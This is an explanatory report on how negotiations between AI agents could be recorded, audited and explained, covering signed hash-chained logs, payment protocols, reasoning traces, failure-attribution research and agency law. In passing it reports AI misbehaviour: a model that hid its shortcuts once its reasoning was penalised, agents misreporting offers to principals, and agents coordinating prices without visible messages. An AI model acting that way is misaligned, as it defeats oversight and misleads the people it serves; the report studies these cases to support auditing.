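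An arbiter who does read everything must still word a ruling carefully. "The seller got less than half of the surplus" states neither side's limit, but a seller who knows that its own limit was $40 and the price was $52 can work out that the buyer would have paid more than $64.

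## What records and protocols make a negotiated outcome auditable?

An arbiter can rule only on what somebody recorded, and the permission stored for Muse didn't show what Matt Robb thought he had allowed. To check the bicycle sale, an auditor would need:

- the mandate in force at each moment, since the seller might have raised the minimum to $55 an hour before the agent accepted $52;
- the identity of both agents and their principals, and the exact model behind each agent, since a developer can replace the model without renaming the product;
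- every offer, with the time the agent sent it;
- every approval an agent asked for, what its principal saw when deciding, and the answer;
- the final terms, and an acceptance of those same terms from each side.

The transcript contains the offers and acceptances. Each side privately holds the rest of the information needed for an audit, and some of it may be lost unless the software saves it.

### Five questions for an auditor

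*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the verdict an audit should reach, divides it into five parts, and names a property of the record that each part depends on.

| Property | The auditor's question | A bicycle record that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log notes that the agent made an offer but omits the price |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits that a filter blocked the agent's first attempt to send the seller's address |
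| Policy checkability | Can anyone tell whether the agent complied? | The log has no place for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log doesn't show that the agent hired another agent to write its offers |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | The agent's developer can edit the log without leaving a trace |

Checking a rule can give the result "complied", "violated" or "undecidable". Nian and colleagues prove that if the record lacks a field that a rule depends on, the rule is undecidable however many events the log contains. Suppose the seller's agent had to get approval before giving out the address. A log of every message will show that the agent gave the buyer the address, but without a field for approvals, nobody can tell whether it broke the rule.

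An empty field is also ambiguous, since the agent may never have asked or the software may not have saved the answer. The researchers suggest that systems may have to mark the start and end of each stage explicitly, but they leave the problem open.

The researchers grade the integrity of records on four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. Next come logs that only accept additions, then logs in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, and finally logs with digital signatures that an outsider can check. Only two of the existing approaches they surveyed had cryptographic or tamper-evident protection. Delay is a poor excuse for leaving it out, because checking and recording each action before an agent carried it out added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, too little for a person making a sale to notice.

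The framework was designed mainly for one organisation's system and its log. A negotiation produces two logs, and their owners may disagree about what happened.

### A record that neither side can rewrite

Signatures and fingerprints can give both sides a shared record without a trusted record-keeper. The method works as follows:

1. Each agent has a private key for signing and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, and changing a single character of the message makes the check fail.
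2. The seller's agent signs its first message and sends it.
3. The buyer's agent checks the signature and calculates the message's *hash*, a short fingerprint that depends on the whole text. It puts this fingerprint in its reply and signs the two together.
4. Every later message carries the fingerprint of the one before it in the same way.
5. Both sides keep all the messages.

A toy fingerprint shows how this exposes an alteration. Multiply the previous message's fingerprint by 10, add the price, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. The first three bicycle messages then look like this:

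| Message | Fingerprint it carries | Its own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Seller's agent asks for $65 | None | 65 |
| 2. Buyer's agent offers $45 | 65 | 695 leaves 16 |
| 3. Seller's agent asks for $58 | 16 | 218 leaves 24 |

Suppose the developer of the seller's agent wants it to look like a tougher bargainer, and changes the buyer's $45 to $35 in the seller's copy. Message 2 now has the fingerprint 6, but message 3 still contains the old one, 16. The developer can correct message 3 and sign it again, because it came from their own agent. But the buyer's agent's signature on message 2 no longer matches the text, and the developer can't produce a new one without that agent's private key.

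Suppose the developer changes their own agent's opening price from $65 to $75. A signature alone wouldn't reveal this, because the developer can sign the new version. But each reply carries the fingerprint of the message before it. The new version's fingerprint is 75, and the buyer's agent has already signed a reply that carries 65. Removing a message would also show, because the next one would carry a fingerprint that matches nothing.

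The toy version is easy to cheat. An offer of $142 would have the same fingerprint as the offer of $45, because the two differ by 97. Real fingerprints are so long that nobody knows a practical way to find two messages that share one.

A message is less secure until it gets a reply. Before the buyer's agent answers message 3, the seller's side could sign a second version that asks for $62. If both versions turn up later, the auditor can't tell which one the agent sent first, but can prove that someone with the seller's agent's key signed both.

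Companies can also argue about which part of a system wrote a message. *SPICE-INTENT-CHAIN* (2026), a proposal for an internet standard, describes a case in which an agent sends a harmful instruction and its operator later denies it, blaming a filter that handled the message afterwards. Under the proposal, every agent would sign the fingerprints of what it received and what it produced, so the operator could no longer credibly blame the filter.

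### Fixing the private records too

The buyer shouldn't see the seller's mandate, so it can't go into the shared messages. Roy and Singh have each negotiating agent keep a private chain of its decisions. Each entry *c* contains the time, the type of decision, the inputs, the reasoning trace and the outcome, and its fingerprint is

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*c*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁),

where *H* is the fingerprint function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end.

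A chain with only one owner offers less protection than a shared one because the owner could change an old entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it. Roy and Singh therefore publish a summary fingerprint on a public blockchain from time to time, which makes later changes to any entry up to that point detectable.

Two negotiating agents could do without the blockchain. If the seller's agent put the latest fingerprint of its private log into each message, the buyer's signed replies would make later changes to that log detectable as well. Each entry would also need a long random number to hide the $40 from the buyer, who could otherwise fingerprint every plausible minimum and look for a match. An auditor could later open the private log, or the seller's side could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that it obeyed a rule.

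### What signatures can't show

A perfect chain proves which messages it contains, but not that no other communication took place. The two principals might have telephoned each other, or one company might run both agents and let them share data. Neither would leave a gap in the chain, because those exchanges were never part of it.

A signature also shows only that someone with the right key signed the message. Andrew Shikiar, head of the standards group FIDO Alliance, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that who is really behind an agent's transaction, and how anyone could confirm it, is unresolved. The fingerprints prove the order of the messages, but each agent writes its own times and could write false ones, so the times need outside support as well.

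It is also hard to prove that the last message of a negotiation arrived. Suppose the seller's agent signs and sends an acceptance of $52, and the buyer's agent stops replying. The buyer now has signatures from both sides, while the seller has no proof that the acceptance arrived. The buyer can deny receiving the acceptance if a cheaper bicycle turns up, or produce it and claim the seller's bicycle if none does. Asking the buyer's agent to sign an acknowledgement gives the buyer the same problem, because the buyer can't be sure that the acknowledgement arrived.

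Agents can't remove all doubt about whether an acceptance arrived by sending more confirmations, because the last message always goes unconfirmed. A marketplace could solve this by receiving the acceptance and recording the time. The agents could also agree at the start how long each offer stays open and what counts as accepting it. Whether such a rule would bind the principals depends on the law.

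### What the current protocols sign

Companies are building protocols, or shared rules for messages, that let agents from different makers deal with each other. The most general is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) describes for software developers. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers purchases by agents, and its current rules are in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*. Mastercard's draft *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) covers proof of what a cardholder authorised. Miller's *Zero-Trust Intent Protocol (ZTIP)* (2026) is a proposal for agents that pass work on to other agents.

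| Protocol | Who signs what | Does it cover the bargaining? |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, version 1.0 | An agent's publisher can sign the "card" that describes the agent | It carries the messages, but this signature doesn't cover them |
| AP2, version 0.2 | The merchant signs the final order. The user signs either that order or a set of limits, and in the second case the agent signs the order | No, only the authorisation, the agreed purchase and the payment |
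| Verifiable Intent, draft 0.1 | The card provider signs the user's credential, the user signs an order or limits, and the agent signs an order made within limits | No, only the authorisation, the agreed purchase and the payment |
| *SPICE-INTENT-CHAIN*, proposal | Each agent signs the fingerprints of what it received and produced | It could, if the agents on both sides used it |
| ZTIP, proposal | Whoever delegates a task signs the authority they pass on | No, only the authority to act |

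A2A can record much of what an auditor needs. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, each task has an identifier, a state, a history and its results. An agent that needs a person's approval can pause the task and give its reason. Ghumare notes that the pause doesn't authorise anything, and that a credential obtained during one pause doesn't automatically cover later messages. If the bicycle agents used this feature, the record would show when the seller's agent asked about the address.

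But the companies running the agents have to preserve this record. Ghumare writes that the standard software keeps tasks only in memory, where a restart erases them, unless a developer attaches a database. The signature on an agent's card proves only that nobody has altered the card. Anyone who relies on it must decide separately whether to trust the organisation that holds the signing key.

### The bicycle sale under AP2

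AP2 and Verifiable Intent use "mandate" for a signed file that authorises a purchase, which is narrower than everything a principal has told an agent. Suppose the buyer pays by card through a marketplace that uses AP2:

1. The buyer signs a set of limits, such as one used bicycle for at most $80 by Saturday. They do so on a *trusted surface*, a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model. The file names the agent's public key, so no other agent can use it. This is an *open mandate*.
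2. The agents haggle. AP2's designers leave this stage to other protocols.
3. The marketplace, acting as the merchant, signs an order for this bicycle at $52.
4. The buyer's agent signs two *closed mandates*, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Each is tied to the order by its fingerprint.
5. Ordinary code at the merchant and the payment companies checks the signatures and the limits, and each returns a receipt.

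If the buyer is present at the end, they sign the $52 purchase themselves and the agent doesn't need to sign it.

In a dispute, an auditor recalculates the fingerprints and confirms that the orders, mandates and receipts match. Under the AP2 specification, these records can then serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". This would help with disputes like Robb's, which depended on what he had agreed to. AP2's designers treat the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so the proof doesn't depend on the agent's honesty.

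By Nian and colleagues' standards, this is a strong record of the purchase. The signatures give it high integrity, and anyone who has the files can check that $52 is within the $80 limit. But it is a poor record of the negotiation, because the files don't include the $65 that the seller's agent first asked for or the $58 that followed, and a price of $79 would pass the same checks. AP2's documentation describes the purchase mandate as capturing the details that the agent and the merchant negotiated, meaning the terms they agreed on.

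The record is even less useful to the seller, because both types of mandate authorise the buyer's agent and AP2 has no equivalent that lets a seller limit a selling agent. The files would therefore not show that the seller's minimum was $40 or that the agent needed permission to share the address.

The buyer also has to be careful about who sees the $80 limit. An agent may show each company only the limits that company needs to check, so it can show this one to the payment companies and hide it from the merchant. However, AP2 allows one company to play several roles. A merchant that also supplied the buyer's payment credentials could see the limit and would have a reason to use it the next time the two bargained.

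AP2 works with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which handles the shopping. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* explains that the business signs its terms and the shopping platform then signs a file containing the business's signature, so neither can later swap the terms. It also says that companies check the signatures on UCP's ordinary requests immediately, but store the mandates as evidence of consent. The ordinary signatures need only show that a message arrived unaltered, so they wouldn't help an auditor months later unless somebody had decided to keep them and the messages.

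### What the card companies add

Verifiable Intent links three signed files. The card provider issues the first to the user, and it is valid for about a year. The user signs the second, which lasts about 15 minutes if it covers a specific purchase, or from 24 hours to 30 days if it sets limits for an agent. An agent acting within those limits signs the third, which has one part for the card network and another for the merchant. This third file is valid for about five minutes, which leaves little time for anyone to misuse it if it is stolen.

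The automatic checks in Mastercard's draft cover the amount, the payee and the merchant, while the product's name, brand, colour and size only provide context. A purchase could therefore pass the checks even if the buyer asked for a medium frame and received a small one for $52. An auditor could compare the order with the description, but would have to interpret the words.

Mastercard's Pablo Fourez (2026) writes in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that the record includes the "interaction between the agent and merchant resulting in a purchase". This is broader than the draft, which covers the authorisation, the limits and the link between the order and the payment, so "interaction" here seems to mean the checkout. The draft also doesn't cover how to settle disputes.

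These schemes may merge. The FIDO Alliance is writing payment specifications that start from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, in a group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports a separate effort to make the companies' protocols work together. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for card payments, has released a draft framework for comment. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let companies register what a consumer authorised and retrieve it before, during and after a payment. The framework would help an auditor find the buyer's mandate, but not the offers the agents exchanged.

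A standard for the conversation may come from Meta, Sierra and their partners. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) lists Shopify, Stripe and Walmart among the companies working on it, and they were still developing it in October 2026. If it comes to cover haggling, its designers could require both agents to sign and chain their offers, since every part of that method already exists.

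Miller's narrower proposal would help establish who is responsible when one agent delegates work to another. If the seller's agent had another agent write the listing, a series of signatures would lead back to the seller, and the second agent could never receive more authority than the first had. But the proposal is only an internet draft, which anyone may submit, and it had an expiry date of 29 October 2026.

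### How vehicles record an agreement

Engineers have designed a much smaller vocabulary for automated vehicles that need to agree on a manoeuvre. The engineering society SAE has published a standard for such messages, J3186, and the European standards body ETSI has been working on its own, TS 103 561. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations*, followed the principles of both in a simulated lane change:

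1. All the cars regularly broadcast the paths they plan to follow over the next few seconds.
2. A car that wants to change lanes but has no gap sends a *Request* every tenth of a second.
3. A car in the other lane that is able to make room answers with a *Response*.
4. The first car sends a *Confirmation* and changes lanes once there is enough space. The second car sends *Status* messages while it does its part.

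All four kinds of message contain the identifiers of both cars, a number for the manoeuvre, and the times when the coordination began and should finish. If the cars haven't agreed within half a second, the request lapses. The manoeuvre also has a deadline, three seconds after its planned finish, so neither car waits indefinitely if the other stops responding.

The second car's part is equally precise, since it must slow at 2 m/s² for one second and then hold its speed. An investigator could check whether it did so by comparing the messages with a record of the car's speed, with no wording to interpret. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (Häfner, Ott and Schmitt, 2023) contrasts such explicit agreements with implicit ones, in which a car detects that another has changed its planned path and infers that the other car is cooperating. After an explicit negotiation, everyone involved can be sure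 that they agreed to the same manoeuvre.

Agents negotiating the sale of a bicycle could use fixed fields for the item, the price, the pick-up day and the offer's expiry time. An acceptance would contain only the fingerprint of the offer it accepted. With free text, even the end of a negotiation can be hard to recognise. Albayaydh and Zhao's software missed two agreements that its language models had reached in conversation. The agents could still chat, as long as both principals knew that only the fields counted.

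A small vocabulary helps less in explaining why agents failed to agree. In Molina-Masegosa and colleagues' design, a car declines a request by continuing its ordinary broadcasts. The record shows that the car refused, but not whether it was busy with another manoeuvre or judged the request unsafe. Fixed fields can also exclude useful trades. If the form had no field for the pick-up day, the agents couldn't trade a Friday pick-up for a lower price.

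Even a clear agreement doesn't guarantee the result. *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) found that almost every failed lane change in its simulations failed after the cars had agreed, mostly because traffic developed unexpectedly. Having cars broadcast their planned paths, rather than assuming that nearby cars would hold their speed, raised the success rate from 57% to 85% in lighter traffic and from 41% to 79% in heavier traffic.

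Cars benefit from announcing their plans because they all need to avoid collisions, but a buyer's agent that announced its next five offers would reveal its limit. Plans are also hard to verify. Häfner and colleagues point out that certificates can show that a message comes from a genuine vehicle, and sensors can check where that vehicle is, but neither can confirm what it will do next. In 2023, they considered it unclear who would be liable if one vehicle acted solely on another's messages, and these manoeuvres were still some way from deployment.

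### Is a reasoning trace evidence?

A negotiating agent may write its plans in its reasoning trace, but it doesn't broadcast them. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* has a principle called *opaque execution*, under which agents can work together without sharing their internal thoughts or plans. An auditor therefore has to get each trace from the agent's own side.

A signature and a fingerprint can show that nobody has edited the trace since the agent wrote it, but not that the written reasons were the real ones. How a developer trains a model can widen the gap between the two. In October 2026, Google described such a case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without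 mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An auditor searching that model's traces for shortcuts would have missed about one in nine before the change and more than one in three afterwards, yet the later traces would have looked much cleaner. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The training run didn't involve negotiation, but a developer of bargaining agents could easily do the same thing deliberately. Suppose the traces often contain sentences such as "I'll accept now, since the seller won't know I could have asked for more." Customers complain, so the developer trains the model not to write such sentences. The model may learn to bargain harder, or it may learn to accept just as early and leave the sentence out. Auditors should therefore also have a record of whether the developer rewarded or penalised the content of the traces.

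An admission in a trace is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. In the PRESENT experiment, an agent wrote that it had misrepresented an offer, so it had evidently noticed its mistake. If the trace had contained no such sentence, an auditor could have concluded very little from the omission.

An auditor doesn't need the trace to check most rules. Nian and colleagues base their audits on actions that bear on a rule, such as messages, payments and approvals, rather than on everything that happens inside a model.

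The trace matters when the seller asks why the agent accepted $52, and the auditor can test the reason recorded there. Suppose the recorded reason is that there was no other buyer. The auditor can give the same model the same messages and instructions, add a note that someone else has offered $55, and see whether it still accepts $52. If it accepts just as often, over enough runs to allow for chance, the agent probably had some other reason. The test needs only the agent's next move, so the buyer doesn't have to cooperate. It does require the exact model and everything the agent had read up to that point. A company that can keep either those inputs or the trace, but not both, should keep the inputs.

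## Who could give the explanation, and what would bias each of them?

Someone still has to turn the records into an answer for the seller. The seller's own agent, the obvious choice, doesn't have the buyer's account of the negotiation, and agents sometimes misreport to their own principals. The table compares five candidates for explaining the $52.

| Candidate | What it can see | Whom it serves | What shading the account could gain |
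|---|---|---|---|
| The seller's agent | The seller's mandate, the transcript and its own reasoning trace | The seller | A satisfied user, and good ratings for its developer |
| The buyer's agent | The buyer's limit and instructions, the transcript and its own reasoning trace | The buyer | A lower price next time |
| A reviewing agent, which reads the record for the seller | Whatever the seller can give it | The seller | Little, unless its developer also made the seller's agent |
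| The marketplace | Both sides' messages, their timing and other sales | Itself, with both principals as customers | More fees, fewer complaints and no blame for its own software |
| An independent auditor or arbiter | Whatever the two sides hand over | Both principals, or whoever pays | More work from whoever pays |

Everyone who could explain the outcome either lacks some of the facts or has something to gain from the explanation. The buyer's agent is best placed to explain why the offers stopped at $52, but the buyer may want another bicycle from the same seller, so the agent has a reason to say "that was all my principal could pay".

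A reviewing agent has no sale of its own to defend. It could point out that the seller's agent accepted $52 without asking again, but it couldn't say whether asking again would have worked. The seller should choose a reviewing agent from a different developer, since a company that reviews its own product has a reason to go easy on it.

An arbiter can see the most if both principals have agreed beforehand to open their records. They could also split the fee, so the arbiter doesn't depend on just one of them. But the whole sale is worth $52, which won't pay for much of a person's time.

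### Comparing two accounts

An arbiter could ask both agents what happened and compare their answers. Suppose the seller's agent reports that the buyer's agent called $52 its final offer, and the buyer's agent denies it. At least one account is false, but the contradiction doesn't show which one, or whether the agent lied or misread a message.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of how well AI models use such contradictions. A Claude model made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on overlapping reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the model that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy on the route decisions stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

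Anthropic compared the models with a reference strategy that ignored a scout once its reports contradicted those of two others. The bicycle sale has only two agents to ask, so the arbiter needs another source. A signed transcript can settle what the agents wrote to each other. If they disagree about something not in it, such as the buyer's limit, the arbiter needs private records.

Some disagreements arise even when neither agent has said anything false. The seller's agent may sincerely call $52 a fair price while the buyer's agent sincerely calls it a bargain. Comparing the agents' accounts works best on specific facts, such as who proposed $58 and when. The arbiter should collect both accounts before either agent sees the other's, because otherwise one could copy.

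### When agreement proves little

Two matching accounts are strong evidence only if the agents tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each agent misreads a certain type of message 10% of the time, and a misreading always produces the same false account. If their mistakes are independent, both will be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is therefore

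0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.81) = 1.2%.

If the agents are copies of one model and always misread the same messages, they will agree every time and be wrong 10% of the time, so the second account adds nothing to the first.

Real copies fall between these extremes, but they can be very alike. In one Anthropic experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started a software project together, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. Anthropic expects agents with different backgrounds and models to vary more.

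The seller could therefore have a model from another developer check the account. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* used this kind of check in its study of supply contracts. GPT-4o-mini had extracted the agreed terms from the conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the task for 300 of them. The two models always agreed on whether there was a deal. They also agreed on the quantity in all 276 deals and on the payment in all but one, where a negotiating agent had entered the price per unit instead of the total.

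That is good evidence that models can reliably identify the terms two agents agreed to, but it doesn't show that they can tell why the agents agreed to them. If the buyer's agent falsely wrote "this is my final offer", two models from different developers might both repeat that claim as the reason for the price.

The agents' explanations may also agree, without any planning, because the same story suits both agents. The seller's agent can report that the buyer wouldn't go higher, and the buyer's agent can report that the seller wouldn't go lower. The two accounts fit together and both principals are content, even if neither agent tested the other's limit.

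Anthropic found that agents can coordinate without planning it in messages. Three to eight agents sold the same product at identical costs, each aiming to maximise its own profits. When they had a private channel, they used it to agree explicitly on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board, so a search of their messages would not have exposed the coordination.

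These agents were all sellers, so high prices benefited all of them. The bicycle's buyer wants a low price and its seller wants a high one, so their agents are less likely to collude over the price. The experiment didn't test whether agents on opposite sides would coordinate what they tell their principals. *Colosseum* (2026) audits collusion by measuring how much a group of agents gains from it and by having a language model judge their messages. An arbiter could similarly look for deals that suit the agents' developers better than the principals.

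Adding agents and taking a vote isn't a reliable remedy either. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. This suggests that one arbiter with both sides' records would do better than a panel whose members each have part of them.

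### How well can anyone find the mistake in a log?

Researchers have tested whether AI models can read the log of a failed task and find out what went wrong, which they call *failure attribution*. The model has to name the agent responsible and the *decisive step*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset, which contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent that caused the failure and 14.2% for naming the step that caused it. The task is hard for people too, as the experts who labelled the logs worked slowly and sometimes disagreed.

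By October 2026, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, had raised these figures to 72.3% and 52.7%. Their method works as follows:

1. It maps which steps used the results of which earlier steps.
2. It marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements.
3. It traces where each suspected error came from and what it affected later.
4. A language model compares the suspects and judges which correction would have saved the task.

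In one example, agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. They answered five, but the correct answer was six. The method traced the error to a step where an agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in a table that another agent had retrieved correctly.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the harder Who&When cases but the right step in only 6.9%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason. Those cases involved 5.7 agents on average. In a negotiation between two agents, a random guess would be right half the time, so naming the right agent is even weaker evidence that the explanation is correct.

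Methods do much better on errors that researchers have planted. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying the beginning of a successful run and then inserting a mistake. On 300 of its text-based cases, Deng and colleagues found the exact step where the error occurred 80.3% of the time. The correct answers are more certain because the researchers inserted the errors, but a planted error may be easier to notice than a natural one. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the dataset's single-agent cases because models already solve nearly all of them.

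A reviewing agent would therefore have a fair chance of finding a clear mistake by the seller's agent, such as misreading an offer. The evidence it needs is often in the log. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read 95 failed runs in full. In 72% of them, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

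An agent that stops too early is harder to diagnose. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied failures by customer-service agents, most of which gave up before finishing the job. Only 66 of 596 failures contained a step that demonstrably made success impossible. For the others, the researchers labelled the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step. A rule that always blamed the last step was right in 67% to 96% of cases. On failures with a demonstrable decisive step, it did about as well as chance.

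Accepting $52 without another try looks like giving up. A reader that always blamed the final message would pick the acceptance and seem perceptive without understanding the negotiation. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how much a method improves on such simple rules. Several published methods still clearly outperform these rules on other data.

A reader also needs to know what information the agents had. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 220 failures. Its main method correctly identified the step responsible in about 30% of cases with the agents' inputs and a description of the system, but in only 17% without them. Someone with only the bicycle transcript is closer to the second case, because the transcript doesn't include the two agents' instructions.

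In all these tests, the agents work together for one principal, everyone agrees that the task failed, and there is usually a correct answer to compare the result with. Even so, *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for several defensible explanations of the same failure. The bicycle's seller may count $52 as a failure while the buyer counts it as a success, so they wouldn't even agree that there is a decisive mistake to find.

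There may be no such mistake. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) discuss failures between organisations in which the evidence is divided and no single step was decisive. The opening price of $65, the buyer's instructions and the lack of another buyer may all have contributed to the $52 price. Nian and colleagues consider tracing who caused an outcome to be largely an open problem when agents delegate work to one another.

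### When the marketplace keeps the record

A marketplace that hosts the negotiation can see causes that neither agent knows about. *LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) proposes an exchange where people's personal agents negotiate through a shared message system. One agent asks for proposals, others send offers, and the first agent accepts or rejects them. The exchange checks the format of each message, enforces a policy on when an agent may accept, and keeps traces and audit logs.

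The strictest policy makes an agent wait for all the offers, as the tent buyer did, while a looser one has the agent close the deal at the first valid offer. If a seller missed a better offer because of the looser policy, the operator would be the natural party to explain that, but it would be criticising its own rule.

Lorenzoni and colleagues tested LLM-X, an early prototype, with 5 to 12 scripted programs in place of language models, and measured speed and message volume. They didn't test whether the logs could explain a deal. The design also removes sensitive details from messages, which protects the principals, but an explainer could need some of those details.

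An operator's own software can also cause a failure that appears from the log to be an agent's fault. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the 58 runs in one part of the Who&When dataset had ended when a model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labelled the dataset mostly blamed one of the other agents. They had no stake in the matter, but a marketplace would have a reason to leave such a mistake uncorrected.

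Fees also bias the marketplace. Suppose it takes 10% of each sale, so it earns $5.20 at $52 and would earn $6 at $60. If the seller's agent asks for more, the marketplace might gain 80 cents, but it risks losing the $5.20 if the buyer leaves. So it has little reason to tell sellers that their agents accept too early.

The conflict is worse if the operator also supplies the agents, because it then has to judge its own product. It may also hold both principals' mandates, which would let it give the fullest explanation but also favour one side. Such arrangements already exist. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* mentions FishBargain, an agent from the second-hand marketplace Xianyu that bargains for individual sellers. In the keyboard sale, Meta owned the marketplace, supplied the agent and reviewed the agent's conduct after the complaint. Its finding of no privacy breach may well be correct, but it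 was not independent.

Principals don't have to depend on the operator's copy of the messages if each side keeps its own signed record, as the companies in the tent prototype do. The MACH Alliance also had the software write a record when a negotiation ended without a deal, since auditors ask about those cases too. The operator would still be the only source for some facts, such as how many people it showed the bicycle to.

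A marketplace with thousands of logs could at least find out which agents fail most often. Zhang and colleagues found that their methods were better at this than at explaining individual failures, because some of the methods' errors average out.

### Testing an agent before it negotiates

A principal can also have an agent audited before using it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* proposes such an audit, based on 9,840 negotiations between agents running on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer and a seller bargained over the quantity and total payment for a supply contract, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was.

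The audit estimates three things:

- **Efficiency.** The agents achieved 95.4% of the greatest possible total surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for rational bargainers, which matters if delay is costly.
- **Who gets the surplus.** When both sides used the same model, the buyer received 40% on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models.
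- **Reliability.** Agents on the weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the strongest.

These figures could help a principal choose an agent, but they depend on the other side and on the settings. When the strongest models from different companies met, swapping which one was the seller shifted the split of the surplus by 7 to 18 percentage points. The researchers told the agents how costly delay was for each side, and these settings accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the split. An audit may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model negotiates with different instructions. The models were no longer the latest by late 2026, and the researchers deliberately left out the approval rules and other safeguards that companies normally add.

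Even a perfect audit couldn't settle a complaint about the bicycle. Suppose both agents ran on Qwen models and the 70% average carried over. The seller would get 30% of the $40 surplus, or $12, and the expected price would be exactly $52. The seller's agent might still have misread an offer that would have led to $58, so the average can't establish why this sale ended as it did. Results also varied between the Qwen models, with buyers receiving from 53% to 91% of the surplus. For the bicycle, those shares would mean prices from $58.80 down to $43.60.

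If an agent signs a loss-making contract in 0.6% of negotiations, 100,000 negotiations will produce about 600 of them. The company could truthfully tell each of those 600 principals that its audit found such contracts to be rare. An arbiter could use the audit to judge how likely a mistake was before opening the file, but would then have to read the messages from that particular sale.

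## Who must answer to whom in law?

If the seller had hired a human broker to sell the bicycle, the broker would owe the seller an honest account of the sale. This duty is part of *agency law*, which governs people who act for others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) sets out the American rules, and judges widely treat it as authoritative, although it isn't a statute. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The agent is a *fiduciary*, who must put the principal's interests before their own.

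| Duty | What a broker selling the bicycle must do |
|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act for the seller's benefit, and not settle for $52 as a favour to a buyer who may bring more business |
| Confidentiality | Keep the $40 minimum from the buyer |
| Authority | Stay within what the seller has authorised and follow lawful instructions |
| Care | Bargain with the competence and diligence normal for a broker |
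| Information | Make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the seller would want or that matter to the job |
| Accounts | Keep accounts of the sale and show them to the seller |

Kolt (2026) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that an agent must also disclose its own breaches and, in a dispute, show that it disclosed enough. A broker who let the $40 slip would have to admit it without being asked. But the duty to inform covers only what the broker knows or should know, which doesn't include the buyer's $80. The law therefore requires about as much as one side's agent can truthfully provide.

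A human agent's authority depends on what the agent could reasonably believe the principal wanted, not just on the literal instruction. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant told only to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant probably has authority to pay a courier $150, even though others charge $100 and $75. By the same test, the "Allow Always" setting that Matt Robb chose for Muse wouldn't settle whether a human assistant could have invited a stranger to his house. A court would ask what a reasonable assistant would have understood him to mean.

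A sale can bind the seller even if the broker had no authority to make it. This happens when something the seller said or did gave the buyer good reason to believe the broker had authority. The seller must then honour the sale, but can try to recover any loss from the broker.

A broker may act for both sides only if both principals consent after hearing the relevant facts. Even then, the broker must tell each principal whatever would reasonably affect that principal's judgement. The buyer's $80 limit would affect the seller's judgement, but the broker must also keep it confidential. A company that supplied both agents in a sale would face the same conflict if it owed these duties.

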